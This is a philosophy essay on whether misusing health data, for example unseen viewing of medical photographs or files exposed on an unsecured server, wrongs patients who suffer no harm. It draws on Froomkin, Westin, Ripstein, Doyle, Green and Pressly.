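# Privacy as control over information, and whether misusing health data can wrong people it does not harm

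## Froomkin's definition of privacy, and the difference between harming and wronging

Informational privacy concerns information about a person, as distinct from their body, home or decisions. The modern debate began in 1890, when the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, worried by newspapers and photography, argued in an essay that the common law already contained a right to privacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy* follows the idea from that essay to the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data law, enforceable since 2018. Medical records are a hard case because sick people have little choice about handing over their information, and hospitals now use it for many purposes besides treatment.

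Suppose a hospital analyst copies the record of a woman's treatment for depression, without permission, into a file he is using to test appointment software. He looks through the record to check that the software has read the dates correctly, and he deletes the file the next morning. The woman never finds out. Her care, her job and her insurance stay the same, and she goes on trusting the hospital.

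Someone might say she has nothing to complain about, since she has lost nothing. Someone else might say she has a complaint even if nothing came of it, because the analyst made a decision about her record that was hers to make. To choose between these answers, we need a view of what privacy is and whether it is possible to wrong a person without harming her.

### Froomkin's working definition

A. Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, gave a definition that favours the second answer. In *The Death of Privacy?*, Froomkin (2000) defined informational privacy as a person's "ability to control the acquisition or release of information about oneself". The article is mostly a survey of surveillance technology in early 2000 (street cameras, phone tracking, workplace monitoring, biometrics) and of the legal remedies then available. Its title is a reply to Scott McNealy, the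 chief executive of Sun Microsystems, who had said that people had "zero privacy" and should get over it. Froomkin needed a working definition for the survey and did not offer it as a full theory.

Froomkin acknowledged that privacy also includes things his definition leaves out, such as bodily and social autonomy, self-determination, and the ability to create zones of intimacy. Control over personal information, he wrote, is central to some of these and "alien to none of them". He also noted that his definition differs from the concept of privacy in American constitutional law, which lawyers often divide into a right to be left alone and rights to make one's own choices about intimate and other personal matters.

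He then assumed, without arguing for it, that informational privacy is a good in itself and worth protecting, "although not at all costs". In a footnote he set aside the economic view of Richard Posner, who in 1978 had treated privacy as an intermediate good, meaning something valuable only for what it helps people get. Posner thought personal privacy generally inefficient because it lets people hide disreputable facts and shifts the cost of discovering them onto others. Froomkin listed some critics of this view and referred doubtful readers to an article by the legal scholar Jerry Kang.

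That footnote matters a good deal in the case of the woman with depression. If privacy is good in itself, she was without something of value for a night, whatever followed, whereas if it is only a means, she lost nothing of value unless the loss of privacy had further effects. The phrase "not at all costs" still allows that the software test might have been worth it.

Most of Froomkin's article concerns the collection of data. He thought it reasonable that most privacy law regulates databases, since the worst consequences of losing privacy usually come later and require a database. But he focused on collection because a person has "significantly less control over personal data once information is in a database". Holders can easily share the data, and it is hard to eradicate. They can also combine it with other data to create information that the person never gave to anyone. In his example,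 a security camera intrudes much less if an operator only watches the live picture than if someone archives the tapes and indexes them by who appears in them. He concluded that the most effective way to control information about oneself is to avoid sharing it, and that the law should help people do that where possible.

Froomkin conceded that total secrecy is rarely practical, and he noted that in the United States medical data already passed among care providers and the bodies that administer the system. A patient who wants treatment for depression, for example, has to describe the symptoms to someone, who writes them down.

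It also creates a difficulty for his definition. If privacy is an *ability*, and the woman lost most of that ability on the day she became a patient, then the analyst took very little from her. The natural reply is that she kept the authority to decide, which the database could not remove. A homeowner whose lock is broken has lost the ability to keep people out, but strangers still need permission to enter. Froomkin's wording does not separate practical ability from authority, and the older definitions do slightly better on this point.

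### Westin and Fried

Spencer's *Reasonable Expectations and the Erosion of Privacy* (2002) cited Froomkin alongside Alan Westin and Charles Fried. Westin's *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), which Austin's *Re-Reading Westin* (2019) still called foundational, defined privacy as the claim of individuals, groups and institutions to decide "when, how, and to what extent information about them is communicated to others". Fried, writing in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1968, defined it as "the control we have over information about ourselves", and not simply as other people not knowing things about us. He thought this control mattered because respect, love, friendship and trust depend on it, since a person who tells everyone everything has nothing particular to share with a friend.

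All three hold a control account of privacy, on which to have privacy is to have some kind of control over information about oneself. Menges noted in *Three Control Views on Privacy* that critics in particular tend to present this as the standard view. One rival view is that privacy is lost only when someone actually gets the information.

Westin defines privacy as a "claim", while Froomkin defines it as an "ability". A thief who steals someone's information can destroy their ability to control it, but they keep their claim, which is why they can object to the theft. On Westin's definition, then, the woman with depression still had her full claim when the analyst opened her file, however little practical control she had. The philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman objected that defining privacy as a claim presumes, without showing, that privacy deserves protection at the person's own discretion.

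Froomkin's wording avoids that presumption, but a loss of control does not by itself show that anyone was wronged. If the wind carries off a patient's test results, she loses control over them, but nobody has wronged her. To show that someone wronged her, we need a further premise, that he owed it to her to let her decide what happened to the information. This premise is fairly easy to support for medical records, since clinicians accept a duty of confidentiality and patients speak freely because of it. It would need more argument for shopping records or web-browsing data.

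Solove (2002), in *Conceptualizing Privacy*, complained that control theorists rarely define either the information or the control. That someone is a politician, for example, is information about her, but nobody thinks it private. Solove also argued that control cannot mean ownership, because personal information often comes out of relationships. His example was *Haynes v. Alfred A. Knopf*, a 1993 American case in which Luther Haynes sued over a history book that described his past drinking and irresponsibility, and lost. The court based its decision on the book's public interest, but Solove emphasized that much of the story belonged equally to Haynes's former wife, Ruby Lee Daniels, who had a right to tell it.

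A medical record is similar. The symptoms are the patient's, but the diagnosis is the doctor's work, and a genetic result may be as much about the patient's sister as about the patient. So a sensible control account of health data cannot give the patient sole ownership, though it can still give her a say over who else receives the record.

### Acquisition, release and use

Froomkin's definition has two verbs' worth of content. Someone acquires information about a person, or someone releases it. It does not mention use.

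Other definitions of privacy include control over how information is used. In 1995, a Clinton administration task force described privacy as a claim to control the terms on which identifiable information is "acquired, disclosed, and used". In the *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983), a ruling on a census law, Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, gave individuals the authority, in principle, to decide on the "disclosure and use" of their personal data. The court called this informational self-determination. Westin (2003), in *Social and Political Dimensions of Privacy*, restated his 1967 definition and added that privacy also involves "what uses will be made of [the information] by others".

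Froomkin wrote that questions of use and re-use "cannot be avoided", because limits on using improperly collected data are one way to discourage people from collecting it. He treated rules on use as support for rules on collection.

The omission of use matters for health data because the holder often obtained the data properly. A patient tells her hospital about her depression, and the hospital records it. Years later, hospital staff use the record in a study or to build a commercial product, on the hospital's own computers. The hospital has neither acquired new information from her nor released any, so Froomkin's definition, taken literally, implies that her informational privacy is untouched. If the hospital instead sends the record to an outside company for the same purpose, it has released the information and the definition applies. It would be odd if the patient's complaint depended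 entirely on whose computers were used. One could try to repair the definition by saying that she released the information on certain terms, and that control over release includes control over those terms. The hardest test of this repair is the case of companies that train chatbots on therapy transcripts they already hold.

### Harm, wrong, and wrong without harm

To harm someone is to leave her worse off by setting back her interests. To wrong someone is to breach a duty owed to her in particular, for example by violating one of her rights. The two usually happen together, as when a clerk sells a patient's HIV status to her employer and she loses her job. One can also happen without the other, as when a baker opens a better shop across the street and harms the old baker without wronging him.

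The reverse case is a harmless wrong, an act that wrongs a person without leaving him worse off. A man leaves his key with a neighbour so that she can water his plants while he is away. She lets herself in and reads on his sofa for an hour because her own flat is noisy. She opens no drawers and breaks nothing, and he never finds out. Most people would say that she had no right to do this, and that the man is the one entitled to object. Common-law courts take a similar view and let an occupier sue for trespass to land without proving damage. The neighbour's position is also close to the hospital's, because the man gave her access for one purpose and she used it for another.

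The example is enough to show that "nobody was worse off" does not obviously settle whether anybody was wronged, even though a sceptic could explain our reaction in other ways. The neighbour's hour on the sofa may seem wrong only because letting oneself into other people's homes tends to end badly, or because we imagine the owner coming home early.

A second distinction is between *infringing* a right, which means doing what the right forbids, and *violating* it, which means doing so wrongly. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson introduced this usage in the 1970s. Suppose a child outside is having a severe allergic reaction, and a woman knows that her neighbour keeps an adrenaline pen in his kitchen. She goes in without permission and takes it. She has infringed his right over his home and property, but she has not violated it, because she acted well. She still owes him an explanation and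 a new pen. Some philosophers think the word "infringe" is unnecessary and say instead that his right never covered emergencies. That view makes it harder to explain why she would owe him anything.

Medicine has many such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy and Medicine* (2009, substantively revised 2021) lists several widely accepted exceptions to confidentiality, each of which overrides the patient's say. Clinicians should report signs that someone is abusing a child, therapists should warn the likely victim of a violent patient, and officials in an epidemic may require disclosures that they could not demand in normal times. The distinction between infringing and violating a right also applies to research. Showing that a study of patient records saved lives may show that the researchers violated nobody's rights, but not that they infringed none, and they may still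 owe the patients notice or a way to opt out.

Courts have mostly asked about harm. In *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm*, Calo notes that judges require a privacy harm to be "cognizable", "actual", "specific" or "material" before they consider compensation. The woman with depression would have trouble meeting any of these requirements.

Her lawyer might instead argue that losing control over the record is itself a harm. Froomkin's assumption that informational privacy is good in itself supports this, since a person with less of it is to that extent worse off. On that view, the analyst harmed her slightly as well as wronging her. Froomkin even wrote of consequences that go beyond "the simple loss of privacy caused by the initial data collection", as if the loss came first and the damage later. But this argument can make every wrong a harm by definition, so that nobody could test whether harmless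 wrongs exist. It is clearer to keep "harm" for being left worse off in some way beyond the loss of a say, and to argue separately about how much that loss matters.

### Why health data, and what happens to it

In *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law*, Posner later distinguished a person's pure interest in concealing information from an instrumental interest, which rests on fear that others will use the information against her. His example of the pure interest is that people are generally embarrassed to have strangers see them naked, even when no practical consequence follows.

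Health information involves both interests. The instrumental interest arises because patients fear discrimination in insurance, employment and education, and people with mental illness still face stigma. The other interest arises with incontinence, memory loss or hallucinations, which many people find hard to mention even to a sympathetic doctor. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on medicine gives two kinds of argument for keeping health information confidential. The argument from consequences is that patients who trust the promise of confidentiality seek help sooner and speak more frankly, which saves lives and money. The argument from duty is that respect for a person's dignity requires confidentiality.

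The first argument explains well why hospitals need rules, but it has trouble showing that the analyst wronged the woman, whose trust stayed intact because she never found out. A defender can reply that a hospital that tolerated such conduct would eventually get caught. That is a reason to discipline the analyst, but it makes the complaint belong more to future patients than to the woman, whereas the argument from duty gives it to her directly.

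Secondary use means using health data for a purpose other than the care for which a clinician collected it. Research is the most familiar example, but hospitals also use records for audit, planning and commercial products. Often the user first de-identifies the data by removing names and other listed identifiers. American health privacy rules, for instance, list eighteen types of identifier, including phone numbers and full-face photographs.

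Removing the list does not guarantee anonymity. Froomkin described how anonymity can fail in census tables. If only one person in a district belongs to a given age group and ethnic group, a figure published for that group describes that person. A rare diagnosis combined with a small town can identify someone in the same way. Linking a de-identified record back to the person it describes is called re-identification. Some writers hold that even when nobody can do this, people keep an interest in how others use data sets that include them.

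Training an AI model is a newer secondary use of health data. Developers run the records through a program that predicts what comes next in each one, such as the next word of a doctor's note or the next diagnosis code. The program compares its prediction with the actual record and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to bring the prediction slightly closer to the right answer. After a very large number of these steps, the developers keep the parameters and can put the records away without anyone having to read them.

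A model sometimes retains passages from its training data, and users can sometimes extract them, although the model's parameters are not a copy of anyone's file. Researchers call this retention memorisation. A patient who objects afterwards may be able to have her record deleted from the hospital's data set, but the developers have no simple way to remove its effect on the parameters, short of retraining the model without it.

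## Medical photographs viewed by strangers and deleted: can someone be wronged without ever knowing?

The analyst who copied the depressed woman's record worked at her own hospital, so it is hard to be sure that nothing would ever have come of it. *Privacy in the Age of Medical Big Data* (Price and Cohen, 2019) describes a case where harm is easier to rule out. An organisation obtains the data on your smartphone as part of a much larger sweep. Its staff look through the data, including photographs you have taken of an embarrassing ailment, decide that it has no value to them, and destroy it. They live abroad and will never meet you or anyone who knows you, and you never find out what happened.

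The American law professors Price and Cohen use the example to separate two kinds of concern about a breach of privacy. A *consequentialist* concern rests on bad consequences for the person. These can be tangible, such as a higher premium for long-term-care insurance, discrimination at work, or friends learning of an HIV diagnosis, or emotional, such as anxiety that thieves could now steal her identity, even if nobody has tried. A *deontological* concern does not depend on her experiencing any bad consequence, or even learning of the breach. In moral philosophy, consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes, while deontologists hold that some duties bind us whatever the outcome. Price and Cohen concede that the division is a simplification and that some breaches raise both concerns.

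They class the phone photographs as a deontological concern. They write that it is hard to say the organisation harmed you, but that "many think" the loss of control is ethically problematic anyway. They report this view without defending it.

We need to settle two details before asking whether the many are right. Price and Cohen say that the organisation gets the data "unscrupulously or inadvertently", which covers very different conduct. Elliott and Soifer (2022), in *AI Technologies, Privacy, and Security*, say privacy is "lost" when someone comes upon information by chance, and "violated" only when someone deliberately seeks information they ought not to seek. If a software fault sends your photographs to a company, and a technician opens the file to see what it is, you have lost some privacy but have little reason to blame the technician. The case is a better test if the staff know that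 the phones belong to people who never agreed, and open the photographs anyway.

The case also depends on what counts as a bad consequence. Price and Cohen's examples are all things the person would feel or could eventually notice. Some philosophers think that events a person never notices can also make her life worse. If they are right, the staff harmed the phone's owner, and the case is not an example of a harmless wrong.

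### Rights that do not depend on effects

In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein argued that people can be wronged without being harmed. The harm principle is John Stuart Mill's view that the state may restrict what people do only to prevent harm to others. In Ripstein's example, a stranger lets himself into your house while you are out and naps in your bed. He damages nothing and leaves everything clean, and you never learn that he was there. Most liberals think the law should forbid this, but the harm principle, read narrowly, gives no reason to do so.

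Ripstein argues that you object to what the stranger did, not to its effects. He built his alternative, the "sovereignty principle", on Mill's remark that the individual is sovereign over his own body and mind. Roughly, each person is entitled to decide what happens to her own body and belongings, provided she leaves others the same entitlement. The stranger made a decision about your bed that was yours to make, even if the mattress was left undamaged.

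The example resembles the one about the neighbour who reads on the sofa, but it comes with a theory. Under that theory, the wrong is complete as soon as the stranger lies down, regardless of how such visits usually end.

The theory fits the phone easily, since the phone belongs to its owner as the bed belongs to you. But if a dermatology clinic took the photographs and kept them on its own server, the clinic's contractors could open them out of curiosity without touching anything the patient owns. To say that they wronged her, we need either a right over the information itself or a duty that the clinic took on when it promised confidentiality. So Ripstein's nap is good evidence that harmless wrongs exist, but someone could accept that example and still deny that looking at medical photographs is such a wrong.

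The Peeping Tom is a closer parallel, because he can look from a public pavement. The criminal-law theorist Stuart Green, in *To See and Be Seen* (2018), described how American and English law once treated peeping mainly as an offence against property and came during the twentieth century to treat it as an invasion of privacy. He also discussed what he called "pure" or harmless voyeurism, in which the victim and her neighbours never find out, and the voyeur tells nobody, keeps no record and is no more likely to commit other sexual offences as a result. Green thought that such a voyeur does wrong without doing harm, and that such cases must be quite common. One possible example is Gerald Foos, who spent decades watching the guests at his Colorado motel through vents in the ceilings. Only his wife and the journalist Gay Talese knew, until Talese wrote about it in the *New Yorker* in 2016.

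Green gave several accounts of what makes voyeurism wrong. The voyeur invades the victim's privacy, uses her for his own gratification without her consent, and commits a kind of "visual trespass" into her personal space. Green also cited the philosopher John Draeger, who thought the wrong lay in disrespect. Both discussed the legend of Lady Godiva, who rode naked through Coventry to win her husband's tenants a tax cut. In one version, the townspeople chose to stay behind closed shutters out of respect for her, but Tom, a tailor, drilled a hole in his. Godiva was in a public street, so Tom was not looking into a private space, but he disregarded a courtesy that everyone else was paying her.

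Of these accounts, disrespect best fits the case of the phone. The staff have no sexual interest in the photographs. Green's idea of visual trespass doesn't fit either, because it requires the voyeur to look or record while the victim is exposed, and the phone's owner took the photographs herself, perhaps weeks earlier. Green thought that hacking into someone's computer or reading her diary was less visceral than peeping, though still a serious invasion. But the staff do knowingly disregard what she would have wanted. One might doubt that this shows disrespect to *her*, since they treat thousands of other phones the same way, but it would be odd if ignoring everybody's wishes were more respectful than ignoring one person's.

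The legal philosophers John Gardner and Stephen Shute imagined a man who rapes an unconscious woman, wears a condom, leaves no injury, and is never found out, even by her. Almost everyone thinks he gravely wrongs her. Anyone who argues that the person in the photographs was not wronged because she was no worse off must say the same of this woman, or explain how the cases differ. Green agreed that the rapist does wrong, but he resisted treating every breach of autonomy as a harm, since that would make the word meaningless. He thought the law could still forbid undetected voyeurism to prevent harm, because if it were legal there would be more of it, and more victims would find out.

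### Doyle's perfect voyeur

The philosopher Tony Doyle argued in *Privacy and perfect voyeurism* (2009) that there is nothing wrong with perfect voyeurism, which he defined as covert watching or listening that nobody ever discovers or publicises. He thought that voyeurism can do grave harm if someone detects or publicises it, and that the law should punish it severely to that extent.

This position is attractive because it requires a wrong to have a victim. If the phone's owner lives exactly the life she would have lived anyway, someone who thinks the staff wronged her should be able to say what they took from her. One answer is control over her information, but a sceptic will ask why that control matters when nobody ever does anything with the information.

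Doyle rejected three attempts to show that perfect voyeurism is wrong, by Stanley Benn, Daniel Nathan and James Moor. Benn argued in the 1970s that covert observation deceives a person about her own situation. She acts believing she is alone, and the watcher, for reasons of his own, has made that belief false, so he interferes with her attempt to choose rationally. This argument fits the phone case quite well, because the owner would probably not have taken the photographs if she had expected strangers to see them. A defender of Doyle can reply that people often have false beliefs without anyone wronging them, and that this deception did her no harm. Benn's supporters will say that the watcher's intention makes the difference. But then the wrong lies in deliberately overriding her choice, and Doyle's side wanted an explanation of why that is wrong.

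Moor, a philosopher of computing, had imagined a skilled snoop who looks through someone's computerised records and does nothing else. He held that the snoop breaches the person's security even if no other harm comes to her. But this depends on what "security" means. Elliott and Soifer use the word for protection against people who would use information to hurt us, such as by emptying a bank account, and they accept that Doyle's voyeur does not breach security in this sense. If security also includes protection against someone merely looking, then it is privacy under another name, and we still need to know why privacy matters.

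Green, citing Nathan's work on voyeurism, argues that the voyeur infringes his victim's sexual autonomy by using her nakedness for gratification without her consent. A defender of Doyle can answer that all the victim's sexual choices are still open to her. That view of autonomy seems too narrow, since one of her choices was about who would see her. In any case, the argument is little help in the phone case, where nobody is using the photographs for gratification.

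Doyle admitted that the intuition against him persists even when there is no harm, and ended with some thoughts on why. One explanation that suits his view comes from R. M. Hare, whose *Moral Thinking* he cited. Hare thought that we need simple moral reactions for everyday life, because we rarely have the time or impartiality to work out consequences case by case. Real voyeurs get caught, boast, keep tapes or go on to do worse, so it is good that people recoil from voyeurism. They still recoil when a philosopher stipulates that a particular voyeur will never be caught.

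This explanation is plausible as psychology, but it would discredit our reaction to Gardner and Shute's case just as easily. A sceptic who wants to keep that reaction can say that the woman had a right over her body, whereas nobody has a right against others seeing or knowing things about them. That argument is better than the one from harmlessness, but the sceptic has to show that there is no such right.

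### Is there a right against other people knowing?

Persson and Savulescu (2022) argued in *The Impossibility of a Moral Right to Privacy* that there can be no such right. They took it to be a right that others do not acquire information that we reserve for ourselves and a chosen few. Rights correspond to duties, they argued, and duties govern actions, which people can control. But they held that acquiring information is something that happens to a person rather than an action, as when someone with open eyes cannot help seeing what is in front of him. They concluded that nobody can have a duty not to acquire information, or a right that others not acquire it.

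People do control how they get information and what they do with it. Persson and Savulescu assumed that we have rights over our bodies and property, and they accepted that breaking in to learn a secret, or using one for blackmail, can be wrong. On this view, the organisation may well have wronged the phone's owner by breaking into her device. But the view also implies that seeing the photographs added nothing to the wrong, and that a being with X-ray vision who looked into the phone without touching it would violate none of her rights.

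Persson and Savulescu supported this with an argument about God, which they described as close to conclusive. Many believers think that God knows everything about us and is morally perfect. If we had a right to privacy, God would violate it constantly and so could not be perfect. A reply, *God and the Possibility of a Moral Right to Privacy*, objected that the argument depends on contested claims about whether God exists or could exist, and that a right to privacy might hold only between human beings. Many people would not mind a dog seeing them undressed, and might say something similar about God.

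Theology aside, the argument from passivity has a problem. Dying is not an action either, yet a right to life is a right against actions that cause death. In the same way, a right to privacy could be a right that others not *set out* to learn certain things. Persson and Savulescu come close to granting this when they discuss someone who comes across a person lying naked in the street. They think the first glimpse is innocent but that continuing to stare may well violate a right, and they class staring as a wrongful means of getting information. They suggest that the starer is taking advantage of a misfortune, or humiliating the person if she is conscious. But someone who stares from across the road touches neither her body nor her property. If he violates a right of hers while she is unconscious, it is hard to see which right it could be, other than one that most people would call a right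 to privacy. The disagreement depends on what makes a means unacceptable, and Persson and Savulescu explicitly offer no guide to that.

### Harm that nobody feels

Foos told Talese repeatedly that his watching was "harmless" because his guests were unaware of it. The philosopher Boonin (2017), writing on the blog *What's Wrong?*, connected this claim with the adage that what you don't know can't hurt you. He rejected both and held that a Peeping Tom can harm people who never discover him.

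Whether that is right depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. According to hedonism, only experiences count, so an event that never affects your experience cannot harm you. Foos needs something like this to be true. Thomas Nagel argued against hedonism in his 1970 essay *Death*. If hedonism were right, a man whose friends betray him and mock him behind his back would suffer no misfortune so long as they stayed polite to his face. Nagel thought it more natural to say that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because betrayal is bad, rather than the other way round.

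There are two main alternatives to hedonism. On desire theories, your life goes better when what you want happens, whether or not you find out. The phone's owner wanted strangers not to look at her photographs, and they did, so her life goes slightly worse. On objective-list theories, some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people regardless of what they want or feel. An objective-list theorist could add privacy, but that would assume the answer more than argue for it.

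Desire theories need to limit which desires count. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a seriously ill stranger on a train, wanting very much for her to recover, and never hearing of her again. If she does recover, it seems strange to say that *his* life has gone better. Desire theorists usually respond by counting only desires about one's own life. The phone owner's desire that strangers not see her photographs still counts, since it concerns who sees her own body. But so does the wish that nobody on another continent find one's holiday pictures dull. A desire theorist must either accept a very large number of tiny harms of this kind or find a principled way to exclude some of them.

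In an essay in The Point, the political theorist Lowry Pressly offered a more specific account of unfelt harm. He imagined a bored hacker on the other side of the world who sees your every keystroke and never does anything with what she sees. Like Nagel, he argued that the violation must be bad before you discover it, because otherwise we would be saying that you feel violated because you feel violated. He explained why it is bad for you by describing what a self is. The crow skull on his desk does not change when someone looks at it through his window, but your self depends partly on how other people see you. While nobody knows about your searches for a medical ailment, you can still be, for other people, someone who has it or someone who doesn't. Once the hacker knows, you lose that possibility with respect to her, and with it some of your openness as a social being.

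Pressly held that being watched by one unseen person differs only in degree from being watched by a worldwide audience. He was unsure whether the harm ends when the watcher dies or forgets. He thought it was hard to see how the watching could matter much after that, but it could still have been bad for a time, just as it is wrong to steal someone's television even if you return it after the Super Bowl. On this account, the phone's owner suffered a small harm that lasted about as long as the reviewers remembered the photographs.

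Pressly's account is subtle, but it may find harm in too many places. It is not obvious that the phone's owner loses anything when she becomes definite in the minds of staff who would otherwise never have thought about her. On this account, she would suffer the same loss if a passer-by innocently noticed her coming out of a clinic. Pressly insisted that the harm goes deeper than a failure of consent, comparing "known without permission" to "stolen without permission". By the end of the essay he had partly retracted this, allowing that there may be something "essentially permissory" about being known. If permission does belong in the account, then the account depends largely on the owner's say over her photographs.

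In his later book, *The Right to Oblivion* (2024), Pressly moved further from the control account. He agreed that we have, or should have, rights to control information about ourselves, but said that this is not what privacy is for. The Nation (2025) reported that he blamed the idea of private information as property for the common notion that privacy is irrelevant to people with nothing to hide. He thought privacy is valuable because it protects against the creation of information in the first place. This is a serious challenge to Froomkin's definition, but it bears less directly on the phone case, because the owner had already created the photographs herself.

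Elliott and Soifer agree with Pressly that how others see us matters, but they describe this interest more practically. People usually know more about themselves than others do, so they can choose what to reveal to whom. A teacher may be strict with her pupils and silly with her friends. Elliott and Soifer call this "persona-building" and think it matters for autonomy, partly because people learn who they are from how others respond. They take Doyle's voyeur as evidence that people have an interest in privacy itself, apart from any fear of what others might do with the information.

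Posner's example in *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law* is almost the same as Price and Cohen's. Someone secretly takes nude photographs of a woman, and a stranger in a remote country sees them before they are destroyed. Posner said that this would not harm her in any practical sense. But if she learned of it, she might feel at least passing distress, which he counted as a harm even if it has no rational basis, like nightmares after a horror film. He said her grievance would be different and stronger if the stranger blackmailed her or published the pictures. So for Posner, as for Doyle, it matters whether she learns of it, although Posner was describing harms and did not say whether an undetected viewer does wrong.

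### If the owner finds out

Suppose a journalist obtains the organisation's logs a year later and tells the owner what happened. We know from real cases how such news can affect people. Green described the case of Barry Freundel, a Washington rabbi who secretly filmed women undressing for a ritual bath and pleaded guilty to 52 counts of voyeurism in 2015. Eighteen of the women testified at his sentencing. One said she had fallen into a deep depression and begun using drugs, and others had become afraid of public restrooms and locker rooms.

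The staff do the same thing whether or not the journalist turns up, so on Doyle's view, whether they do wrong depends on a later event that they do not control. He could reply that they take a risk with someone else's feelings, and that taking it is wrong from the start. This is a sensible reply, but it greatly narrows his thesis. No real voyeur can be certain that nobody will find out, so Doyle's argument would not excuse any of them.

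Her reaction is also a problem for him. She is upset about what the staff did a year ago, and if they did nothing wrong then, her indignation is mistaken. Posner's comparison with horror films has the same problem, because a man who has nightmares after a film knows that the monster was not real, whereas she is distressed about something that did happen. If the distress is the only harm, the journalist caused it as much as the organisation did, and an organisation that cared about her welfare would have a good reason to keep the incident secret.

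Someone who thinks she had a right can say the organisation owes her the truth because it wronged her, even though hearing it will leave her worse off. This conclusion is uncomfortable, but most people accept it in cases of infidelity and medical error. Those who believe in unfelt harm can say finding out reveals one harm and causes another. They should probably concede that the second harm is much larger, since the depression and fear that victims describe began when they found out.

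### If the viewer is someone she knows

Suppose one of the reviewers went to school with the owner. He recognises her, looks at the photographs, deletes them and never mentions it. Most people would find this worse than if a stranger had looked.

Elliott and Soifer can explain why, since she has a persona to maintain with an old schoolfriend but not with a reviewer abroad. For the same reason, their account is weakest in Price and Cohen's original case, where she was never going to present herself to the reviewer and gets no response from him to learn from. They could say that people care how even strangers see them. That is true, but relying on it makes the interest at stake much weaker.

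The philosopher Solomon (2010), answering a reader's question about a man who had peeped at his roommate, suggested that the man was probably harming their relationship even if she never found out, because secrets get in the way of friendship. A consequentialist can count that as an ordinary harm. To exclude it, we have to imagine that the schoolfriend never behaves any differently. Doyle must then say that the schoolfriend's looking is as innocent as the stranger's. The defender of rights has a smaller difficulty, because the owner's right over the photographs seems to be the same against both men. She can solve it by saying that friends also owe each other loyalty, so the schoolfriend breaches two duties and the stranger one.

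Green described a case that nearly everyone finds hard to explain. A woman's lover or doctor peers through her window while she undresses. He already knows what her body looks like, so he learns nothing new, yet he has plainly invaded her privacy. In a medical version, a woman's dermatologist, who has examined the same ailment many times, opens the medical photographs on her phone while she is out of the room. On Froomkin's definition, it is doubtful that he has acquired any information about her. On Pressly's account, she has no openness left to lose with respect to him.

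I think the best explanation is that his permission to examine her did not let him look whenever he liked. But the example also shows that these cases seem wrong partly because they involve bodily privacy. Green listed freedom from scrutiny in private settings separately from control over personal information. To test informational privacy alone, we should replace the photographs with a line of text, such as a note that the owner once had treatment for haemorrhoids. It seems less bad for the strangers to read that, although she could still reasonably say it was none of their business.

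### If the viewing does her some good

Suppose, finally, that a reviewer notices that the phone has stopped backing up its photographs and fixes the setting. The owner never finds out. Six months later she drops the phone in a river, recovers her pictures from the backup and shows them to a doctor, who finds them useful.

On Doyle's view the staff owe her nothing, and it may even be a good thing that they looked. Those who base her complaint on unfelt harm face a different problem. If the backup was worth more to her than the lost privacy, the staff left her better off overall, so she has no complaint if a complaint requires being worse off. They can reply that the staff still harmed her in one respect, and that this is enough for a complaint. But people often do us small harms while helping us without wronging us, as when a friend wakes us up to catch a train. The difference seems to be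 that she never agreed to what the staff did, so her complaint has to come from something other than the harm.

This is the easiest of the three changes for the defender of rights to handle. If Ripstein's stranger fixed a dripping tap before he left, you might be glad of the repair but would still want to change the locks. The drawback of the view is that a person can have a complaint against someone who did her nothing but good in practical terms. The view also becomes harder to hold as the benefit grows. If a reviewer noticed signs of melanoma in the photographs and found a way to warn the patient, few people would think he should have looked away, although he might still owe her an explanation of how he came to see them.

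Price and Cohen proposed a principle of reciprocity, on which using patients' data without individual consent is more appropriate the more those patients benefit from it, especially if the data is relatively de-identified. They also allowed that fairly shared benefits can sometimes outweigh a violation of privacy. That is compatible with harmless wrongs, since a justified infringement is still an infringement. But we can't learn from them or from Ripstein's example how large the benefit has to be, and a repaired backup is clearly not enough.

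## Medical files exposed on a server that almost nobody opened: what exactly is lost?

The staff who went through the phone looked at its photographs, so the only question was whether looking wronged the owner. A hospital can also expose records to strangers without anyone looking at most of them.

In an invented example, a hospital technician moves 100,000 patient files to a new server and forgets to set a password. For three weeks, anyone who finds the server's address can open the files. An intruder finds it, copies one folder of 20,000 files to his laptop and leaves the rest alone. He reads 500 of the copied files, gets bored and never goes back. The hospital then closes the server, the police recover the laptop, and the logs show exactly which files he copied and which he opened. He has told nobody what he read.

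The intruder read 500 files, copied another 19,500 without reading them, and never touched the remaining 80,000. The file names were only numbers, so he learned nothing about a patient by copying a file. If the file names had included patients' names and the files had come from a psychiatric clinic, he would have learned something about 20,000 people just by reading the list.

The number of these patients who lost privacy can differ from the number who had a right infringed. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt (2020), in *Too Much Info*, give the example of a woman who invites strangers to watch her at home. She has less privacy, but the strangers have not violated any right of hers, because she invited them. Whether someone can also infringe the right to privacy without reducing anyone's privacy is much more controversial, and the 80,000 unopened files are a good test of it.

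### The unused X-ray device

On the access account, people lose privacy only when someone gets the information. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt state a version of this for the right to privacy. They hold that a person's right is infringed only if the person has involuntarily lost control over access to the information and someone then actually accesses it. They take "access" to mean roughly that someone comes to know the information, so copying a file is not enough. On this account, 500 patients lost privacy, and the intruder infringed the rights of the same 500.

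The main argument for the access account comes from Judith Jarvis Thomson. In her 1975 article on the right to privacy, she imagined a neighbour who invents an X-ray device that sees through walls. You no longer control who can look at you, even at home with the door closed. But Thomson held that he does not violate your right to privacy until he trains the device on your wall. William Parent adapted the example in 1983 to apply to privacy itself. In his version, the neighbour has already focused the device on the house but refuses to use it. Parent thought that this neighbour threatens privacy without yet taking any away. Philosophers call such examples threatened-loss cases, and use them to argue that control accounts wrongly imply a loss of privacy.

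The untouched files are like Thomson's house before the neighbour aims at it, and the copied but unread files are like Parent's. Read literally, Thomson's wording might even cover all 20,000 files, since the intruder had in effect aimed his device at the whole folder. She probably assumed that anyone who aims the device also looks.

Menges points out that these cases are less far-fetched than they seem. The American and British intelligence agencies that Edward Snowden exposed could easily have looked at the data they collected about a great many people, but mostly did not. Prison officers can often look into a cell by camera at any time, even if they rarely do. The prison example doesn't clearly support the access account, though, because many people would say that a prisoner under a camera has little privacy even on a day when nobody is watching.

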